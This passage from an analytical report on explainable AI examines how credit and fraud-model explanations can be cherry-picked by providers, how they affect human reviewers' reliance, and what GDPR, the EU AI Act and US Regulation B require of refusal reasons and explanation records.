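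Random variation between runs probably explains little of the disagreement between methods, because Krishna and colleagues used large samples or ran the methods until the results settled. Much of the disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. But a provider that has not decided what to measure can pick whichever result it likes.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions to see how they chose between them. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched the participant's intuition. In 23% of cases, participants preferred LIME or SHAP because the data were in a table. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had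 no clear way to decide.

Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when someone else will use it to hold the provider to account. An analyst who expects prior convictions to matter may sincerely discard the one explanation that ranks race first. One participant instead took an explanation dominated by age and race as a possible sign of biased data. Both would have been responding to the same chart, and a defendant would never learn which of them had prepared the report.

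### Choosing the explanation that suits the provider

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, group the motives a provider might have for exploiting this freedom into limiting liability, promoting beliefs and making money. To limit its liability, a provider might use fairwashing, or blame an accident on human error when a design flaw contributed to it. A provider with strong views on immigration might report only the parts of a model's explanation that support them. To make money, a bank might give useful advice to the applicants it wants and impractical advice to the rest, or a provider might tell a job applicant to learn a programming language and show them an advertisement for a course in it.

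These scenarios are hypothetical, but they are plausible because the explanations in them stay technically correct. To show the range of choice, Goethals and colleagues list the results of several counterfactual algorithms for one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank that wanted to avoid the subject of sex could use either of the first two.

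*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this practice precisely. A provider has a procedure that can generate several explanations and a criterion for ranking them. The provider cherry-picks if it reports any explanation other than the one its real criterion ranks first.

The definition is hard to apply because the auditor sees only the criterion that the provider discloses. In one of their examples, a refused applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. Another raises her income to €26,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. The first changes fewer features, two against three, but the second is slightly closer to her actual data, at a distance of 1.02 against 1.04 once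 the features are on a common scale. A provider can compare both, choose the one without gender, and then announce that it ranks explanations by distance. This would raise no suspicion, because both criteria are standard.

Hinns and colleagues also simulated an audit. The provider explained a model of census incomes but avoided any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. It claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes. The auditor had the code and could generate the same candidates, yet found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In the first 100, eight reported explanations were worse than an available alternative by the provider's stated criterion.

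If 8% of cases show a discrepancy, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of showing none. The auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the auditor can see every candidate, which few applicants or journalists could. Even then, the auditor may find no discrepancy if the provider discloses a criterion chosen to fit its selections.

Scores for the quality of explanations don't help much in telling an account of a decision from a defence of it. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between runs that could change any feature and runs that could not change sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average. The program stops at the first counterfactual that works, so ruling out some features can lead it to one with fewer changes. An auditor who looked for unusually poor explanations would miss these cases.

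They recommend that providers declare the full procedure, including random seeds and computing budget, and that regulators agree on standard procedures for each industry. An auditor who reproduces the declared run can confirm that the explanation could have come from it, but not that the provider tried nothing else first. Standards that the provider did not set therefore protect better than disclosure alone. An auditor who can query the model can also test the effect of gender without relying on the provider's choice of explanations.

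### Do explanations shift the blame?

Selective explanations might also change whom people hold responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* argues that after-the-fact explanations can shift blame away from developers in two ways. An algorithm that appears to give reasons looks more like an agent that acted on them, so people may blame the algorithm. And a counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income" suggests that the applicant was in control, even if she had no practical way to earn more. Developers could encourage both impressions to escape responsibility.

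Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested part of this argument, which all three had helped to make. In three studies with 1,153 participants, they asked how much people blamed an AI system, its developers and its users for harmful decisions. In the first study, they found that giving simple explanations had no effect on how much people blamed the system, developers or users. When an explanation was openly discriminatory, such as one citing gender or race, people blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame.

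This is evidence against the claim that an explanation by itself turns the algorithm into a scapegoat. It does not settle the claim about applicants, because Lima and colleagues measured blame for the system, its developers and its users, but not for the person refused. They also cite an earlier study in which a machine's explanation of its mistake reduced the blame on its users. Their result on discriminatory explanations supports both sides of the debate, because frank explanations can direct blame to the people responsible, as accountability requires, but this gives those people a reason to choose less frank ones.

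Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that accountability needs explanations. Someone who disputes a decision may accept every fact in the file but object to the reasoning, such as the weight given to a debt. Without an account of that reasoning, they have nothing to argue against. The people who run the system also need to know why it made a mistake to prevent the next one. Buijsman accepts that current methods often fall short of this. He recommends avoiding systems whose output largely replaces the decision, and giving AI a supporting role in which a person can still explain the result without referring to the model's internal workings.

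### What a stated reason commits the provider to

Babic and colleagues have doubts about SHAP, but they defend requiring decision-makers to give reasons. Although a provider can invent a reason, others can examine it once it is stated. They compare this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution must set out its case and the defendant can challenge it. They also acknowledge the danger that reasons serve only to placate people, as "a sort of opiate for the masses".

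The letter about the large debt lets the applicant ask whether the debt is hers and whether the lender would have approved her without it. She can look for people with similar debts whom the lender approved, and ask for evidence that such debts predict default. If the lender later gives a different reason, she can point out that the letter gave another. She could do none of this without a letter, so even an incomplete reason can be worth having.

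The value of checking an explanation depends on what the provider has claimed. The statements in Zhou and Joachims's experiment were checkable and often true, but they described past defendants and would have been true whatever the system did. If the lender writes only that "people with large debts default more often", the applicant can verify this without learning anything about her own refusal. A statement such as "your score was 80, our limit is 50, and you would have scored 40 without the debt" is riskier for the lender, because a single run of the model could prove it false.

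The lender should therefore separate its account of the cause from its justification. The account should give the score, the limit and the result of changing each reported fact, using a procedure the lender fixed before it saw the case. The justification should come from a person with authority over the lending policy, who can explain why the lender counts debts and why it set the limit at 50. An applicant could then accept that the debt caused the refusal but dispute that it should have, and she would know whom to ask.

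## Checking what the explanation does to the people who review decisions

When an applicant asks about a refusal, the person answering may be a loan officer who reviewed the model's recommendation. According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), the officer is meant to have the final say, consider circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, and be able to override the model or pause its use if it seems biased. In the lender example, the officer might discover that the missed payment is someone else's.

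This safeguard works only if the officer disagrees with the model when it is wrong. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong recommendation. An explanation could reduce over-reliance by exposing a bad reason, but it could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. An officer who sees 50 points next to "missed payment" may feel surer of the refusal without checking the payment record. Martens and colleagues warn that people may follow flawed advice simply because the explanation fits what they already believe.

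### Confidence without accuracy

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues at the University of Porto and the fraud-detection company Feedzai reported on 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. The cases concerned credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. Participants saw each case's data and the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, with short reasons derived from them. The chart's design stayed the same, but the software calculated the values in one of eight ways, which differ in how they fill in absent features. Participants then marked each case as a risk or not and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

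The results are odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and each ratio compares the odds of greater confidence with an explanation to the odds without one, so 1 means no difference. Three versions raised the odds by roughly half, with ratios of 1.49 for values with an average case as the baseline, 1.55 for values based on counterfactual cases, and 1.58 for conditional values. If people were strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would mean 61% with one. The other five ratios were also above 1, but four were too close to 1 to rule out chance.

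No version of the explanation reliably improved reviewers' accuracy, but the study does not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The odds ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, with standard errors of 0.14 to 0.23. For the version with the highest estimate, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right 77% to 87% of the time with this version. Marginal values, usually the better choice for a refusal letter, had the lowest estimate, and at the bottom of their interval accuracy would fall from 80% to 68%.

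Higher scores on standard quality measures, such as deletion tests, were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence. The version that participants found clearest fills in each absent feature independently of the others, which produces especially unrealistic cases.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough scrutiny. Their data show the conditions for this bias more than the bias itself. Reviewers did much worse when the model's score was far off, but the researchers did not separately test whether explanations made reviewers more likely to follow a wrong score.

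Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well, so loan officers may react differently. Five of the seven authors are affiliated with Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has no obvious interest in finding that explanations fail to help. The team released its review data, but outsiders cannot rerun the part of the study that used Feedzai's own transactions.

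An earlier experiment with professionals gave similar results. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, with 500 transactions in each condition. TreeInterpreter, in the table below, is another attribution method for tree-based models.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Average time | Decisions they were sure of |
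|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 79 seconds | 12% |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 67 seconds | 27% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 66 seconds | 33% |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 58 seconds | 36% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly change their accuracy, but they were significantly more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter. When the software showed randomly chosen features instead, the analysts were just as accurate, at 82.7%, though less confident.

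The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the explanations. This difference was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

The extra confidence did not change how often the analysts referred a case to a senior colleague, which is some evidence that a rise in reported confidence can be harmless. The analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for part of the rise, although confidence fell when they reached the random features at the end. Some Feedzai staff worked on both this study and the 2026 one, so the two are not fully independent.

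Explanations do not always raise confidence. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found average confidence between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, whether or not participants saw an explanation. A provider therefore has to measure the effect of its own explanations on its own reviewers.

### When the model is wrong

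A randomised study of clinicians tested more directly whether explanations help people catch a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. Their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

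| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Clinicians could in principle have noticed this and ignored the prediction, but most of the damage from the model's bias remained.

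The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Given that interval, they may have undone more than half of the loss, but a hospital could not count on that. Heatmaps also require more interpretation than a list of named features. A chart with "age 80 or over" at the top would have shown the bias more plainly, though we cannot tell from the study whether clinicians would have acted on it.

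Explanations may add little even when the model is useful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### Tasks in which explanations helped

Explanations have succeeded most clearly in tasks where people can use them to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

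The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones, where people could more easily find the exit themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because following them took about as much effort as solving the maze. When the software turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong answer. Over-reliance also fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents.

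Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this account, over-reliance is partly a response to working conditions. A loan officer who has two minutes per file and gets no credit for finding mistakes has little reason to study even an accurate explanation.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the recommendation. They list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to check, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the two together did better than either alone only three times, and each time they also did so without the explanation. Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed feature importance, including those in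 studies of lending, fraud and reoffending.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. Their standard is also strict, since an explanation could help a reviewer without making the reviewer and the AI together perform better than the AI alone.

More recent experiments partly support them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. Some of that rise may come from having another chance to think, because the explanation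 always came last.

The results were very different for LSAT verbal logic questions. The AI was right on six of ten questions. With its answer alone, students accepted 62.5% of its correct answers and replaced 27.5% of its wrong ones with the right answer. With an explanation written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. The students' overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, higher than the AI's 60%.

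A written argument about a short text is easier to check than a verbal description of shapes, which fits the theory. But readers could presumably also check the explanations written by human experts, and those raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Each group had only 20 students, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the visual and verbal experiments differed in several ways. The successful explanations were arguments in prose, not attributions, so the result does not apply to a SHAP chart.

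*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a task closer to office work. People with AI help checked the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt them. The study compared them with people who had no AI help, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations.

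Lending involves both kinds of task. A loan officer cannot check in advance whether an applicant will default, and learning that a missed payment contributed 50 points does not make the forecast easier to judge. The officer can, however, check whether the applicant really missed the payment, and an attribution may help by showing which entry to look up first, especially if the software links that entry to the original record. None of these studies tested this with loan officers, but it is a more promising use than asking them to judge the score from a bar chart.

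### A test that an organisation can run

A provider can test its explanations by randomly assigning its own reviewers to three groups. The first sees only the application, the second also sees the model's recommendation, and the third sees the recommendation with the explanation. The second group is essential for separating the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that an early test of SHAP with anaesthetists compared the full system only with unaided doctors, so nobody could tell whether the explanations contributed anything. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used all three conditions in a loan-approval experiment, along with other kinds of explanation, and gave participants eight practice applications first.

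A fourth group can receive faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this by shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians. If reviewers do as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the real ones is not helping them. The provider should use past or invented applications for all groups, so that no real applicant is harmed by a deliberate error.

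The test also has to include cases in which the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, a limitation that it acknowledges. In such a test, anything that makes people more obedient improves their accuracy. The following invented results show how this can hide a failing safeguard:

| Result | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
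|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 50% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time | 86% | 87.5% |

Overall accuracy rises with the explanation, but reviewers miss 80% of the model's mistakes instead of half. The provider should therefore report the first two rows separately, as Cohen and colleagues do. Comparison with the group without AI also helps identify over-reliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* counts a mistake as over-reliance only if unassisted people got the same item right, which avoids blaming the AI for questions that everyone finds hard.

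Finding cases with a known right answer takes some care, because a lender knows which approved borrowers repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. It can fill this gap by planting errors, such as another person's missed payment in a file that also contains a bank statement proving payment on time. The right decision then follows from the lender's own rules. Some cases should also come from a deliberately biased model, as in the clinician study, because a reviewer who can spot a clerical error may still overlook a bad rule.

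Small tests can miss a serious effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 50% to 35%, the provider needs about 170 reviews of wrong recommendations in each group, and more if each reviewer contributes many reviews. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, each group needs about 1,700 reviews in total. The provider can reduce this to about 850 by raising the share of wrong recommendations in the test to 20%, then adjust the overall accuracy to reflect the real error rate.

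Raising the share much further could change how reviewers behave. In an earlier study, half of the transactions were fraudulent and explanations appeared to restore accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated it with the real fraud rate of 15%, counted the cost of each type of mistake, and found no benefit from the explanations. Reviewers should also have the same options as in their normal work, including referring a case to a colleague.

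Reviewers should rate their confidence after each decision, and the provider should average the ratings separately for right and wrong decisions. Suppose adding explanations raises both averages from 3.5 to 4 out of 5. The reviewers feel surer, but their confidence is no better a guide to which decisions need a second look. A useful explanation would raise confidence mainly in the right decisions, or lower it in the wrong ones.

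If explanations reduce the correction rate, the provider can ask reviewers to decide before they see any AI output. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used this two-stage procedure for loan applications. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which making people think before they saw the AI's explanation reduced over-reliance but also led them to reject more correct advice. The provider should therefore test the new procedure in the same way. Participants in that experiment performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a survey of which screen reviewers prefer cannot replace the test.

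## Giving reasons that meet the law and recording how they were produced

Applicants who are refused a loan have a legal right to reasons, whether or not an explanation helps the loan officer who reviews the decision. In the EU this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in the United States from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither law mentions SHAP or LIME, so a lender has to work out which of the attribution scores it can produce would meet its legal duties.

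### A refused phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

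That decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. When CK went to court again, the Vienna court noticed that the score she had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation apparently described a different result from the one used to refuse her the contract.

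The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose: the personal data behind each factor, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's answer. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

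### What the explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the organisation used and, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), understand how it used them.

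Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But the organisation must still explain its system, however complicated it is. For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

Commentators read that suggestion slightly differently. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) presents what-if information as part of what an organisation must provide. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, calls it a good method. The second reading is closer to the judgment, which leaves the national court to decide whether such information is sufficient.

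The Vienna court had also asked about a longer list of items, including the influence of each input on the rating, which is roughly what feature attribution measures. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list, so the judgment does not oblige anyone to produce attributions. The Court did hold that CK could demand an explanation of how the company had reached the actual result, including why it differed from the one she had received.

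Dun & Bradstreet also could not withhold an explanation simply by citing trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A judge could therefore see the expert's list of other people's scores even if CK never did. This gives legal support to confidential audits that a lender might otherwise resist.

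### Whether a SHAP ranking would be enough

A SHAP ranking alone would probably not satisfy the court. For the applicant who scored 80, the ranking would be "missed payment, large debt". From this she could learn which data mattered most, but not how the lender used them or what would have changed the result. Adding the Shapley values would not give her this information, because they do not measure the effect of removing a feature. The lender would come closer to what the court described by telling her that without the debt she would have scored 40 and got the loan.

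The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude some technically defensible explanations, such as conditional Shapley values that credit a feature the model doesn't use, surrogate models, and averages over retrained models that had no part in the decision. Marginal Shapley values for the model in use fit the wording better, provided the lender states what background data it used.

For this lender, the formula itself might be the best explanation. The court objected to complex formulas, but this one is simple: 40 points for a missed payment, 20 for a large debt and another 20 for having both. The court did not discuss any particular explanation method, so a national court might also accept a ranking that came with a clear account of the score and the limit.

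This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. CDBF notes that an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, treated credit scoring itself as such a decision. Lenders in that case relied heavily on the score. A lender whose loan officers really weigh each case could argue that the right does not apply, but the argument would be weak if an officer approved every recommendation.

Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumer borrowers a right to an explanation of automated creditworthiness assessments. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR's similar wording as an important guide to what that explanation must contain, but acknowledges that not everyone agrees. The GDPR may change too. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that a proposal to amend it was still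 before the European Parliament.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under Article 86, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

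Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. According to Kowalski, human involvement does not change a system's classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines. The Act places the duty to explain on the deployer, its term for an organisation that uses a system. A lender must therefore explain the role of its scoring model even if another company built it.

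A list of attributions would not fulfil Article 86 either, because it does not describe the procedure. The lender would have to state, for example, whether the model refused the application automatically or an officer decided after seeing the score. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It therefore adds most when a person decides with help from a model.

The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover classification, technical requirements and the duties of developers and users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the postponement in the same way. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general date of 2 August 2026, given in both Holistic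 AI's *Article 113* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

It is less certain whether an applicant can use the right yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Under the amended Article 111, the Act also covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards, though the Act's prohibitions still apply. Read literally, this exempts a private lender from Article 86 for any scoring system it uses today, unless the design later changes in this way. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

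An applicant could reply that lawmakers chose which provisions to postpone and did not include Article 86. If the right covered no existing systems, it would have almost no effect for its first 16 months. This argument about purpose is reasonable, but the wording of Article 111 favours the lender. A lender that relied on that wording would take a legal risk for little benefit, since it may owe the applicant an explanation under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive anyway.

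### Specific reasons under United States law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant and either give the reasons or say that the applicant may request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

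The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that no principal reason may be left out. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An American notice can therefore be a short list of accurate factor names, which would probably be too little under the European judgment.

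For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Or it can compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard on which more points are better:

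| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 45 |

Compared with all applicants, this person is 30 points short on debt and 20 on payment history, so debt comes first. Compared with those who just passed, the gaps are 10 and 15, so payment history comes first. On a scorecard that adds points, each gap is the size of the feature's marginal Shapley value when the comparison group is used as background data. The choice of background data can therefore change the main reason even when the lender follows the commentary exactly.

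A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor. Shapley values are a natural extension of the two methods, but the commentary does not explain how to divide points that come from a combination of factors.

In the first of its two circulars on complex models, issued in 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In a footnote, it warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. This fairly describes LIME and surrogate models. Exact Shapley values are not approximations in the same sense, but a lender would still have to show that they identify the principal reasons.

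Under the 2023 circular, a lender using the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms may not tick the nearest item if it does not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

Both circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw much more easily than it can change a regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. A lender should confirm that a circular is still in force before citing it, and should base its notices on the Act and Regulation B, which require accurate and specific reasons even if the circulars are withdrawn.

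*The Attribution Impossibility* warns that retraining can change the reason in a notice, as when income and debt-to-income ratio swap ranks. That does not make the original notice inaccurate, because the law concerns the factors scored by the model that made the decision. It is a more serious legal problem if two runs of the explainer on the same model produce different principal reasons, because the lender then needs some basis for claiming that the one it sent is correct.

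### The 2026 change to Regulation B

A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. Under it, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral policy fell more heavily on a protected group. The lender could defend the policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy could not reasonably meet.

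The change does not remove the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, which the bureau cannot amend. It also remains illegal to treat applicants differently because of a protected attribute, or to deliberately use a permitted feature as a substitute for one. State laws and other federal laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, have their own rules on discrimination.

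Before the change, someone could begin a claim under Regulation B by showing a gap in approval rates between men and women, without proving intent. Now a claim under Regulation B has to show that the lender treated applicants differently because of sex. The lender's stated reasons may get more attention as evidence of such treatment, although a lender can choose reasons that make either an approval or a denial look justified.

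### What New York examined in the Apple Card inquiry

The Apple Card inquiry shows that a regulator may need much more than the explanations individuals receive. In November 2019 a software developer complained publicly that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences, and customer service staff could not explain them. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

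The department published its findings in March 2021. It had analysed the bank's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, reviewed internal records and policies, and interviewed witnesses and people who had complained. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, and it found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. Spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories, and for the individual complaints the bank could point to differences in credit scores, debts, income or missed payments.

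The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. With better individual explanations, the bank might have answered some of the complaints much sooner. But those explanations could not have shown whether it treated women fairly as a group, because each one concerns a single applicant and the comparison required data on all applicants.

The finding is also limited, because comparing people with similar credit characteristics shows whether the bank treated them alike but not whether those characteristics themselves disadvantage women, for instance when a couple's loans have always been in the husband's name. The department considered deliberate discrimination and also disparate impact, which a federal inquiry under the amended Regulation B would no longer have to consider.

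### A record for each explanation

When a regulator or court asks about a refusal, the lender must be able to reconstruct the explanation. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months, but with a complex model, those records would not be enough to reproduce a Shapley value.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Three items define the question: the model and output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline or background data. Four concern the method, including how it fills in absent features, how it samples, and which random seeds it uses. The last three are a randomisation check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. They present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

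Their worked example is a credit model with 14 features, explained by exact marginal TreeSHAP values with 1,000 background cases. The example is short enough to be practical, but it shows that a completed checklist can reassure readers more than it should. It lists accuracy as an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is an average squared error and the model outputs a probability, so the typical error is the square root, about 11 percentage points of default risk. The example also omits the stability measure that the checklist requires. It reports no sampling error either, although another draw of 1,000 background cases would give somewhat different values.

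A lender needs a few entries that a research paper does not, such as the decision limit and the date on which it fixed the settings. Suppose it replaces its formula with a neural network that reads 30 facts about each applicant. The refused applicant again scores 80, and the limit is still 50. An invented record for her refusal could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why the score was 80 and not the average of 30, and which changes would have brought it below 50 |
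| Model | Version 4.2, with the score and decision logged on 12 October 2026 |
| Method and version | Marginal Shapley values from KernelSHAP, with the software release and number of samples |
| Background data | 200 randomly chosen applications from 2025, stored with the record |
| Correlated features | Total debt and monthly repayments form one group, fixed in January 2026 |
| Seeds | 20 seeds, with the results of every run |
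| Stability over 20 runs | Total debt first in 12 and monthly repayments in 8; as a group, debt first in all 20 |
| Stability over 20 retrained models | Debt group first in 19 |
| Result | Debt group 35 points, missed payment 9, everything else 6 |
| Known limits | The points do not show what a change would do; separate queries do |

The points add up to 50, the difference between 80 and 30. The lender should also check that the explained score matches the logged one. In CK's case, that comparison would have exposed a problem. The lender should keep every run, because keeping only the chosen one would hide any search for a convenient result.

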